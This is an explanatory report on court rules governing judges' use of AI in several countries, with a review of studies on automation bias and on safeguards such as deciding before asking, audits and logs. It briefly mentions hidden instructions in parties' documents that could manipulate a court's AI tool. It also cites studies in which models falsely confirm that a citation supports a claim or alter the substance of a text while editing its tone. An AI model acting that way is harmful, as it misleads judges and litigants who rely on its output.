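Nearly all court rules on AI bar it from deciding a case, but they differ on how much of the work leading up to the decision it may do. England and Wales allows summaries, New South Wales keeps generative AI out of the analysis of evidence, and Quebec asks judges to consider the effect of using a tool as well as the task they give it. Most of these texts are guidance or recommendations. The European Union has binding rules, but the main duties they set for AI used in courts do not apply until December 2027.

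Few dispute that judges should not delegate their decisions to AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an Australian survey of guidelines abroad, reports that the Canadian Judicial Council directs judges never to delegate their decision-making authority to AI. That principle would not have stopped the café judge, because she never chose to delegate anything. The details of each rule therefore matter more than the principle.

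### Lists of tasks

Judges in England and Wales have had official advice on AI since December 2023. The latest version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, October 2025), lists three potentially useful tasks: summarising large bodies of text, preparing presentations, and administrative work such as sorting emails. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently.

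The guidance warns against using AI for analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This objection is about the quality of the tools, so it will weaken as they improve. It also concerns public chatbots, whereas English judges have Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their own secure system. A judge who found Copilot's analysis convincing might conclude that the warning no longer applied to her.

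The guidance has a much firmer rule elsewhere: judges must always read the underlying documents. A judge who follows it can use a summary to find her way around the file or refresh her memory, but she saves little reading time. The guidance also does not generally require judges to describe their preparatory work, so the parties may never learn about the summary.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October 2026. The statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who introduce AI into the courts, and it leaves the 2025 guidance in place. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the statement's central rule, that AI must not determine the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". Unlike the objection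 to chatbots, this rule would still hold if the tools became excellent. But an AI assessment that a judge thinks over and accepts, as the café judge did, might influence her reasoning without displacing it.

The statement also restricts judges to approved tools, which must store data in the UK and have no access to the web. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the courts have run pilots on building chronologies and analysing documents, neither of which is on the 2025 list. A steering group oversees the pilots, so this is planned expansion rather than creep. Still, the list alone would give a judge an outdated idea of what her own courts were trying.

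American federal courts have no national list of tasks for which AI may be used. Their interim guidance, issued on 31 July 2025, encourages each court to consider defining those tasks for its approved tools. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance to the Senate that October. It cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, and urges extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, judges and staff should verify everything the tool produces and consider whether to disclose its use. The office called the guidance "temporary guideposts" while permanent policy was in preparation.

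Other guidance for American judges is more detailed. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025) gives general advice from a group that includes Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana judge who wrote *AI in Chambers*. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) lists searching and summarising depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial), exhibits and briefs, and helping to draft routine administrative orders. The list groups depositions with briefs, although summarising evidence is a different task from summarising argument.

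A court can also change its own limits on AI use. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes an earlier statement by the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, that AI was "not presently used" for decisions or for preparing reasons. The court's newer guidelines still bar generative AI from decision-making, but they let judges and staff use approved tools for summaries, chronologies, legal research and proofreading, as Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria* reports. The court adds that these uses do not replace reading or listening to the evidence. Because the court published the change, it is very different from a judge's unnoticed extension of her own AI use.

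### Wider bans

New South Wales, the neighbouring state, is much stricter. Under the guidelines of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment, to assess or analyse evidence in preparation for those reasons, or to edit or proofread a draft judgment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, still listed these guidelines as current in March 2026, while the court was reviewing its separate practice note on generative AI.

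The ban on analysing evidence applies closer to the stage where AI creep might begin than the English list does. But it is unclear whether summarising a witness statement counts as analysis. A judge could argue that summarising is clerical work, or that it is analysis because it requires deciding which parts of the statement matter.

The Australian law firm Cowell Clarke writes in *Using generative artificial intelligence in New South Wales courts* that the guidelines are more relaxed about secondary legal research. So a judge may ask AI about the law, within limits, but may not have it correct the spelling in her draft judgment. This seems odd if the aim is to keep AI away from the merits. The firm attributes the restriction to confidentiality, since a leaked draft would reveal a decision before the parties heard it.

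On 31 August 2026 the chief judges of Quebec's courts signed more detailed common guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, or drafting the reasons for a decision. The guidelines also set a broader test, under which judges must not use AI if its "effect or purpose" is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate reasons.

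The word "effect" matters because a judge can ask for something harmless and still get an answer that shapes her decision. The café judge made her third request to organise the case, but its effect was that nobody decided whether the roofer should have warned the owner.

Quebec's guidelines allow some preparatory work. A judge may have AI build a chronology from facts she has already identified, or write a strictly descriptive summary of a witness's testimony, a document or a sequence of events. AI may help with descriptive selection, which means restating who said what and in what order, but not with normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible. Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* describes the guidelines accurately but omits summaries and chronologies from its list of permitted tasks, which makes the rules seem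 stricter than they are.

In practice the permission may be narrow. The judge must check everything against the source and must not enter confidential or identifiable information. Nine witness statements about a named roofer and a named café would presumably need heavy editing before she could enter them. She must also check the parties' documents for hidden instructions that could manipulate the tool. The guidelines acknowledge that this checking can cancel out the apparent gain in efficiency.

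The courts explained in a press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), that the guidelines are recommendations, despite their firm wording. The courts had reason to act quickly, because *La Presse* had reported in March that a Quebec decision cited cases that do not exist.

### Records, training and audits

Brazil relies more on records. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, issued Resolution 615 in 2025. It lets judges use generative AI as an aid, including for drafting, if they train in its risks and review what it produces. A judge who uses AI to help draft a ruling may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically so that the council and the courts can compile statistics and carry out audits.

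A log of this kind could show AI creep, which a list of tasks cannot, because creep is a change over time. For example, it would show if a judge used AI for one in twenty drafts in January and for half of them by December. But it would not record whether she had made up her mind before asking for a draft, or anything she did on her own phone. The parties would not know what the log recorded unless the judge chose to tell them.

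India's Supreme Court proposed national rules on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 20 June, according to SCC Online's *Courts May Use AI, Judges Retain Control* (2026). Until recently the country had no unified rulebook for AI in its courts, according to The Leaflet's *Explained* (2026). The draft provides for supervision of AI use. It permits AI for legal research, drafting and translation but bars it from deciding cases or predicting bail outcomes, as Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* (2026) explains. Lawyers who used AI to prepare pleadings or evidence would have to tell the court.

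The Indian draft also bars AI from determining a witness's credibility, according to *நீதிமன்றங்களில் ஏஐ பயன்பாடு*, a report in the Tamil newspaper Dinamani. Every AI system in the courts would be audited at least once a year, and a permanent regulator under a Supreme Court judge would set binding standards. Auditors could find that a supplier's update had made summaries worse, but they would be less likely to notice that judges had stopped reading the originals unless the audit also covered how judges worked.

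### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI tools more than the judges who use them. Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if its supplier intends courts to use it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a set of facts. Suppliers of high-risk systems have duties in areas such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, do not count as high-risk.

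Article 6 exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that only perform a preparatory task. The exemption applies only if the system poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The supplier makes the initial assessment and could plausibly describe a summarising tool as preparatory. But whether a summary influences the outcome depends on what it leaves out and what the judge reads afterwards, and the supplier doesn't know either in advance.

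The classification also depends on what the supplier intends the system to do, and creep changes what people do with it. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's duties. In principle, that might apply to a court whose judges began using a general chatbot to weigh evidence. If that use developed gradually, it would be hard to say when the purpose changed.

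Article 14 is unusual among these rules in naming automation bias. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and can disregard or override that output. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this approach for focusing on suppliers and neglecting the design of the tool and the setting where people use it. An on-screen warning would more easily satisfy a duty to raise awareness than help a judge who has four other trials that month avoid relying too much on the output.

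These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Annex III also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. In 2025 the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, issued a guideline advising arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers to AI. It also advises them to avoid handing over tasks such as legal analysis or the interpretation of facts where this could influence their decisions, and encourages them to consult the parties about their use of AI. Consultation gives the parties a chance to object before a summary has had any influence. The English guidance does not give them that chance. But the guideline is voluntary, and parties can agree to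 something quite different, such as using the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator.

### The café judge under four sets of rules

The table shows how four of these regimes apply to each of the café judge's five steps. Where a text does not mention a step by name, the entry is an interpretation of the text's general rules.

| Step | England and Wales | US federal courts | New South Wales | Quebec |
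|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the statements | Allowed, but she must read the statements too | No national rule; she should verify the summary | Unclear; barred if it counts as analysing evidence | Allowed if strictly descriptive, fully checked and free of identifying details |
| Build a chronology | Not on the list, but courts have piloted it | No national rule; she should verify it | Unclear, for the same reason | Allowed only from facts she has already identified |
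| List the issues | Not mentioned; arguably legal analysis, which the guidance does not recommend | No national rule | Probably barred if the list rests on the evidence | Barred, because it means deciding what is relevant |
| Assess the arguments | Not recommended; must not displace her reasoning | Caution against delegating core functions | Barred | Barred |
| Draft the ruling | No express ban; she is fully responsible for it | No express national ban; she should verify the draft | Barred | Barred for the analysis and reasons |

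In England, the judge could ask for the summaries, but her first mistake would be not reading the apprentice's statement. Had she read it, she could have corrected both the summary and the chronology. The English guidance therefore relies mainly on the duty to read, which isn't a rule about AI.

Quebec's rules would bar the first step if she entered the witnesses' names or skipped the check against the original statements. They would bar the second step in any case, because she let the tool choose the events for the chronology. The New South Wales rules would also bar the first step if summarising counts as analysis, and they would clearly bar her later question about the strength of the arguments.

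The American guidance has no obvious stopping point for her, because she did not think she was delegating the decision. A local court could fill this gap with its own list, but it would need to be specific about the third and fourth steps.

### Can a summary stay on the right side of the line?

A rule that allows summaries is based on the assumption that they don't affect the decision on the merits. Quebec's distinction between descriptive and normative selection is the most careful attempt to ensure this, but the two café summaries show how hard it is to apply. Every sentence of the first summary could pass as descriptive, apart from the words "she didn't object", yet the summary omits the cancelled membrane order.

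Quebec's rules reduce this problem by allowing a summary of one testimony or one document. The clerk at the builders' merchant said little except that the roofer had cancelled half of his order, so a separate summary of that statement could hardly leave out the cancellation. An omission is more likely when a judge asks for a single summary of the whole file, which would also save her the most time.

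The "effect" test covers even an accurate summary that decides the case by leaving something out. But the judge has to apply the test herself, and if she doesn't know about the cancelled order, she can't tell that leaving it out affected her view of the roofer. At this point, Quebec's optional self-assessment form has a question about whether the judge's instructions to the tool aim at interpretation or at selecting relevant facts. That question covers her purpose, which she knows, but not the effect of the summary.

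Correcting language may not be safe either. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*, about a similar policy at the High Court of Gujarat in India, points to studies in which language models changed the substance of a text while improving its tone. The café judge softened a paragraph about the owner's honesty by hand. If she had asked the tool to make it kinder, it might also have changed her finding on the owner's evidence.

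### Who would notice a breach?

A ban is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a judge breaks it. A judge in New South Wales could paste a witness statement into a chatbot on her own phone, and the ruling would look the same. The New Jersey intern's use of ChatGPT was discovered only because ChatGPT produced false citations. Some American courts have unwritten policies that amount to "don't ask, don't tell", according to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*.

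Private use is a particular problem in Quebec, whose courts have no approved generative AI tool. A judge there who uses AI for permitted tasks must rely on an outside product and check its privacy settings herself. England and Victoria supply or approve tools, which protects confidential documents and gives judges less reason to use AI on their phones. But an approved tool may make creep easier, because a judge who has Copilot open for a permitted summary can ask it in the same window who has the better case.

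Bans are still useful. Most judges take professional rules seriously, and a clear ban helps a careful judge recognise a limit she might otherwise cross without noticing. It also gives a clerk grounds to refuse. A ban will work best against deliberate use and worst against a task the judge does not recognise as analysis.

### What does personal responsibility add?

All the court rules covered here that address judges directly make them fully responsible for what they issue. In his speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, April 2026), Birss said this might seem like a statement of the obvious. The rule prevents judges from blaming the software and gives the losing party someone to hold accountable. Whether it makes judges check more carefully depends on whether they expect anyone to discover their errors.

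In the earlier checking model, the judge stops checking after 58 clean summaries, because a missed error loses her 1,200 minutes and a check takes 20. Suppose personal responsibility adds embarrassment and complaints equivalent to another 1,200 lost minutes, but only if somebody finds the error. If the other side finds nine in ten invented citations, the expected loss from missing one rises to 2,280 minutes, and she keeps checking until she has seen 112 clean results. If the parties find only one in 20 omissions, the expected loss rises to 1,260 minutes, and she stops after 61.

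The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why responsibility does much more to prevent false citations than to prevent missing facts. Responsibility also comes too late to affect a habit the judge has not noticed.

### The case for flexible guidance

Those who favour flexible guidance can reply that the danger depends less on the task than on what the judge already knows. Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023 and called it "jolly useful". According to Legal Cheek, he explained that he had been about to do the task himself, knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A ban on AI drafting would have prevented this, although he was much better placed to catch a mistake than a judge reading a permitted AI summary of statements she had not read.

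Risk also varies with the tool and the case. The Deccan Herald article contrasts scheduling software that follows fixed rules with a language model that polishes a judgment, and child custody with traffic violations. A single list can't sensibly rank every combination of tool and case. The article proposes that committees of judges, technologists and other experts choose each tool and monitor it for as long as the court uses it. This would allow flexibility without leaving every choice to the individual judge.

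Fixed rules can also become outdated before anyone has learned much from them. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts wants judges to be able to experiment while it prepares permanent policy. A total ban would be hard to apply because suppliers now build AI into ordinary research tools.

Sarah Smith, a trial judge in Illinois, argues that openness can partly replace prohibition. In August 2026 she issued a statement telling lawyers how she uses AI, including to edit her writing and summarise materials, and promising never to delegate a decision. She thought it unfair to demand disclosure from lawyers and offer none herself, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. She told the outlet that AI leaves her more time to "actually do the judging".

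These are good reasons to avoid a rigid list, especially Birss's example. But his safeguard depends on the judge knowing the answer before she asks. If she gradually reads less of each file, she will know less when she asks. Flexible guidance relies on her to notice when she no longer knows enough, but her sense of what is appropriate may have changed along with her habits.

A rule could instead set when a judge may consult the tool. Quebec's self-assessment form asks whether the judge did her own analysis first, avoided basing her reasons on the generated text, and kept a record of her earlier thinking. A judge who answers no, or isn't sure, should not go ahead. By that test, the café judge should have stopped at the fourth step, because she had no settled view of the roofer's case until the tool gave her one. But Quebec's judges are free to adapt the form or ignore it.

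## Which working methods could stop the drift, and have they been tested?

The best-supported method is for people to form their own view before they see the AI's answer. In experiments, this has made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but sometimes also less likely to follow correct advice. Prompts, explanations and training have a mixed record. None of the experiments followed judges over months, so they can show which methods reduce deference in the short term, but not whether any stops AI creep.

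### Deciding before asking

A judge using this method writes down a provisional view before asking the tool for an assessment. This is meant to counter anchoring, because the first formulation she sees is her own. The café judge could have written, "He suggested one layer and she trusted him. Date unclear," and compared this with the tool's answer.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the method on 19 veterinary radiologists, using an AI system that is now old. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings with the image, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

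Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its findings from the start made slightly better diagnoses. The improvement was small because they also followed the AI's mistakes.

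Diagnosing first took no extra time in this study, but the radiologists had to look at every X-ray anyway. A judge has to read the roofer's evidence to form a view of it, so forming her own view first would take extra time if she had planned to rely on a summary.

A provisional view may also give little protection when the judge is unsure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials, from 27 people, in which the AI disagreed with the answer the person had already given. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower. The analysis was exploratory, but the result fits a worry of Nielsen and colleagues, who suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where they are least sure of themselves.

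People may also skip the step. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 doctors, six did not fully follow the instructions, all of them in the group told to use AI as a second opinion. Some pasted the case into the AI without including their own answer. These doctors knew they were in a trial, so a judge working alone might skip the step more often.

Deciding first creates a different danger if the judge then asks the tool only to support her decision. Nielsen and colleagues cite Liu and Li's study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome and then prompted a language model to justify it. Liu and Li warn that judges can easily overlook errors in reasoning that supports what they already think. It would be safer for the judge to ask the tool for the best case against her provisional view, and to ask for a draft only after she has answered that case.

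### Reading the documents first

A judge can also read the key documents before any summary of them, even if she has not yet formed a view. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order on 278 American adults choosing products for an imaginary friend. Participants rated four products, including a camera and a dog lead. They saw an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order, and gave a new rating after each. The researchers sometimes reversed the summary so that it contradicted the reviews.

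The AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position and, unlike the summary, could displace a first impression. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, but they often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

This suggests that a judge who has already seen a summary can still correct her view by reading the statements. But the shoppers had only a few short reviews to read, and the conflict was obvious when a summary praised a camera that the reviewers disliked. A judge who skims nine statements after reading a summary may miss one line about a cancelled order.

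Reading everything removes most of the time AI saves, so a busy judge might read only the documents that seem important and have AI summarise the rest. The café judge would surely have read the statements of the owner and the roofer, and perhaps the apprentice's. She might well have left out the statement of the clerk at the builders' merchant, who was the only witness to the cancelled order. One remedy is to also read one or two of the remaining statements, chosen at random.

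### Keeping the source in view

Nielsen and colleagues think much of the problem comes from chat windows that give a single answer. They propose guarding against omissions with interfaces that keep the whole document on screen and highlight the important passages. This method saved law students time in the experiment described earlier.

Nielsen and colleagues also suggest showing several AI answers side by side. Their main example is Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who consulted chatbots on whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. In a later case, he collected many answers from several models and looked for what they had in common. Nielsen and colleagues argue that a better interface would have made this quicker, exposed weaknesses in his first attempt, and kept a record that others could check.

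For witness evidence, asking for competing readings may help more than asking the same question repeatedly. The judge could have the tool summarise the statements once as the owner's lawyer would and once as the roofer's lawyer would. With the two café summaries side by side, the cancelled order and the £900 saving would stand out because each appears in only one of them. Reading two summaries takes little longer than reading one. But the judge would still miss any fact that both summaries left out, and Nielsen and colleagues argue for their designs but don't report a trial with judges.

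Links from each sentence to its source take even less effort to provide. Whether people use them well seems to depend on how hard the checking is. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A judge can quickly check a date by following a link to one line of a statement, but checking the claim that the roofer's case is stronger would mean weighing all the evidence, which is no less work than deciding unaided.

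A genuine link can also make a false claim look supported, as the study of skin specialists suggested. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) and *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) both warn that a quick review may miss a false description of a real case. To catch the error, the reader has to look for the passage that supports the point, which takes far longer than clicking a link.

### Prompts that make people stop and think

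Designers have tried to counter complacency with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people before they accept an AI answer and require some thought each time. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrates and what should replace it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time.

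Some participants saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others got one of three forcing designs: they had to click to see the advice, answer first and then reconsider, or wait 30 seconds. The results for finding the right ingredient were:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
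| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Explanations did not protect people from bad advice. Forcing helped, but when the advice was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy, possibly because it also led people to reject some good advice. By a rough calculation from the table, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing.

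No forcing design worked significantly better than the others. People tended to like the more protective designs less, so judges may switch off an effective safeguard if they can.

Results for AI that writes text are weaker. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people write answers to workplace questions from a reference document, with help from an older language model. They planted false statements in some of the model's suggestions. They tried making people read the document first, highlight the relevant passage, or write their own answer before seeing the model's.

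These steps improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the false statements. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to the end, even when the two conflicted. A judge could do the same by writing her own paragraph on the first issue and pasting the tool's after it. To prevent this, she would have to choose between the versions and say why.

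A larger experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), gave 214 people AI drafts for five writing tasks, with errors planted in three of the drafts. Before reviewing a draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to say what would change if a step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

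Ghosh and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who answered those questions did better than people who answered the what-if questions, but no group relied on wrong drafts significantly less than the group with no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate review were lower with the assumptions questions than with none (odds ratio 0.45).

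Forcing also failed in a study closer to a courtroom setting, cited in *AI Watchdog*. Its 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations, and three forcing designs did not reduce bias. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that such prompts can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. A judge who must tick "I have considered the alternatives" on every summary will probably learn to tick it without reading.

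### Giving AI only separable tasks

A fixed division of labour is meant to stop the spread directly. The judge or court decides in advance which tasks AI may do, allowing only those that can be separated from the decision. Transcribing a hearing is separable, unlike listing the issues, because the judge can use a transcript without adopting anybody's view of who should win.

In *Using AI for Legal Tasks*, Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, proposes deciding before using AI what it may assist with and what the lawyer or judge must keep as their own work. He thinks checking afterwards is necessary but not enough, because a polished summary can make it feel as though the work of understanding is already done. In the café case, the judge might write on the file, "AI: transcript, index, dates with quotations. Me: issues, credibility, reasons." If she later wanted the tool to list the issues,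 she would have to cross out "issues" on her own list, so she would notice the change.

A note is easy to ignore, so a court could build the division into its software, with a button for each permitted task and no open chat window. The note takes almost no effort to write, but with this method the court loses any time AI could have saved on the merits. The evidence for the method is mostly indirect. In the Los Angeles test with debt claims, a tool did well on a fixed list of factual questions, but nobody tested whether the list stopped people from asking for more.

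### If everything must be checked, what does AI save?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers who use AI more will have to verify more, so AI's net value to them is often negligible. He reasons that AI has no connection to reality and lacks transparency, while lawyers have a paramount duty not to mislead the court. He calls the idea a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and he has not tested it by timing lawyers at work.

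Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the café judge needs 30 minutes to read a witness statement and make her own notes, or 270 minutes for all nine. Reading an AI summary takes 3 minutes, so nine unchecked summaries would save her 243 minutes. Fully checking all nine against the originals, at 20 minutes each, would take 180 minutes and cut the saving to 63 minutes, about a quarter of what it was.

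The argument is much weaker for tasks that take less time to check than to do. Finding where a witness mentioned kerbside voting in 5,000 pages of transcript could take a clerk a day, while confirming that a quoted passage is there takes a minute. The students in Los Angeles were faster and more accurate with the tool, even though they were checking its work. But the judge can quickly check only the passages the tool has found. To be sure that it found them all, someone would have to search the transcript again.

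Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique of Yuvaraj's paper, also argues that AI adds no new duty, because lawyers already check what junior colleagues write, and that editing a reasonable draft is faster than starting with a blank page. It adds that people make mistakes too, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that AI research takes longer to verify than other research. A lawyer replied in the comments that searching for a case that does not exist can take a long time, and that the burden of verification is "as much about what will be omitted".

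The critique is right that the paradox needs timing data, but it contains none. Its comparison with junior colleagues is also weaker than it seems, because a partner can skip some checks on a junior she knows to be careful.

AI might do some of the checking. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) planted contradictions in tax problems. The model ignored the contradiction and answered confidently when asked to solve a problem, but reported it when asked to check the same facts. The judge could likewise ask the AI whether any date in the chronology is more precise than the statement it came from. This check takes seconds and might have caught the 1 March date, but it can't replace a human one. *When Citations Mislead?* found that models appear highly accurate at verifying legal claims but sometimes confirm support that isn't there.

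*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that the tasks where AI would change legal work most are also harder to evaluate. If so, the paradox applies most strongly to the merits of a case, which is where creep would lead. Checking an assessment of the arguments properly means assessing them again, so a judge saves time only by accepting some of the assessment unchecked.

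### Checking a random sample

A court can spend less time checking AI summaries by auditing a random sample. This addresses complacency because someone keeps checking the tool's work after individual judges have stopped. Suppose 50 judges each use ten AI summaries a month, or 6,000 a year in total, and 2% contain a material error. An auditor picks 100 at random and compares each one fully with the original. The probability that all 100 are sound is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so she has about an 87% chance of finding at least one error. At 20 minutes per summary, the audit takes about 33 hours, or 40 minutes per judge per year.

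That calculation assumes that she recognises every error in front of her. If she misses some, the audit is much weaker:

| Errors the auditor recognises | Chance of finding at least one | Error rate that a clean audit could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | Up to 3% |
| Half | 63% | Up to 6% |
| One in five | 33% | Up to 15% |

The last column gives the highest error rate at which an audit would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. A court whose poor auditor found no errors might conclude that its summaries were excellent when one in seven was faulty.

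An audit also measures errors without correcting most of them. If 120 summaries in the year were faulty, the auditor would see about two. Williams objects that sampling suits a fixed set of documents but not AI-generated text, because a judgement about one output does not apply to another. He is right that a clean audit can't show that the summary in the café case is accurate. But a court can estimate how often summaries of one kind, from one version of a tool, contain errors, provided it defines "material" beforehand and repeats the audit when the supplier changes the tool.

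The court can plant errors to test how many the auditor catches. It might remove one important fact from each of 20 summaries and see how many omissions she finds. If she finds four, her detection rate is about 20%. If she then finds one real error in 100 summaries, the true error rate is probably nearer 5% than 1%. But with only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

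The same test would show whether judges themselves still check the summaries, but planting errors in live cases is hard to justify. If a judge misses the error, a litigant could lose because the court deliberately removed a fact from the summary. Even if somebody corrects the summary before the ruling, the judge may already have formed a view from the false version. The parties would have good reason to complain, and judges who knew about the practice might stop trusting accurate summaries.

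Courts could instead plant errors in the files of closed cases, which would harm nobody. But judges would know they were being tested and would probably check more carefully than usual, so the test would measure their ability to check rather than how often they check in their normal work.

### Disclosure and logs

Disclosing the AI output before the decision lets the parties do some of the checking. The café judge could have sent both sides the list of issues a week before the hearing. This would have taken her little time, but the parties might have had to pay lawyers to argue about a document that is not evidence.

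Disclosing AI use can have side effects. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested how people respond to AI advice when they care how using it looks to others. These participants followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They knew the AI was 85% accurate, but when they overrode it, their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time. A judge who must disclose every use of AI might likewise reject a good correction to avoid looking dependent on it.

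Logs can show changes that a judge doesn't notice in herself. A count of overrides is weak evidence of deference, so it is better to record her provisional view, the AI's output and her final view. Where the answer is a number, the court can then calculate how far she moved:

weight of advice = (final figure − first figure) / (AI's figure − first figure)

If she first valued the ruined kitchen at £14,000, the tool suggested £20,000 and she awarded £17,000, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this measure with pathology experts and found an average weight of 0.51, with suggestions having more influence under time pressure. A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable, since averaging two good estimates is often sensible. If a judge's weight rose from 0.2 to 0.6 over a year while the tool stayed the same, that would be direct evidence of growing deference.

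The measure doesn't work for a list of issues, and it depends on judges recording an honest first view. For text, a log could at least show whether the judge opened the statement that a summary was based on, and which tasks she asked the AI to do each month. Software can record this without taking up her time. Judges may object that the log exposes their private deliberations, so a court might let each judge see her own log and publish only combined figures.

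### Unaided work and training

Regular unaided work is meant to prevent deskilling. A judge might handle one file in ten without AI, chosen at random so that she can't pick the short ones. She would lose about a tenth of the time AI saves her. Doing this would also remind her what a full reading turns up, which could make her more alert to what summaries leave out.

The colonoscopy studies give this method less support than one might expect. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell while they were still doing many examinations without AI, so if AI caused the fall, unaided practice alone did not prevent it. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after they stopped using AI altogether. An uninterrupted month without AI might work better than scattered days, but neither study compared the two.

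Training is the most common safeguard, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. The Pakistani doctors who did worse with faulty ChatGPT advice had all taken a course on language models. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did. Artigliere similarly argues that policies and certificates can inform lawyers but can't ensure that they follow the guidance when a deadline is close and the output looks polished.

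People may learn more from seeing AI fail than from a lecture. In a survey of 380 Indian law students for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had come across citations invented by AI said they checked its work more often. But careful students may have found more invented citations because they already checked more, and people tend to overstate how much they check. Still, a course could give judges ten summaries with planted omissions and then show them what they missed, to teach them about an error they are unlikely to discover in ordinary work.

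Williams criticises legal institutions for using training, checklists and review duties as substitutes for evidence about the tools. New York's courts, for example, require AI training for their entire workforce, but their approval of a tool means it is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. A judge can complete the training and still not know how often her approved tool leaves out a material fact.

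### Which methods suit doctors, lawyers and auditors?

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer works well for doctors when the examination is quick and they would do it anyway, as with an X-ray. A hospital can also follow up patients to find out whether its doctors override the AI too often or too rarely. Where the AI is clearly better at a task, a hospital might reasonably accept more deference to it than a court could.

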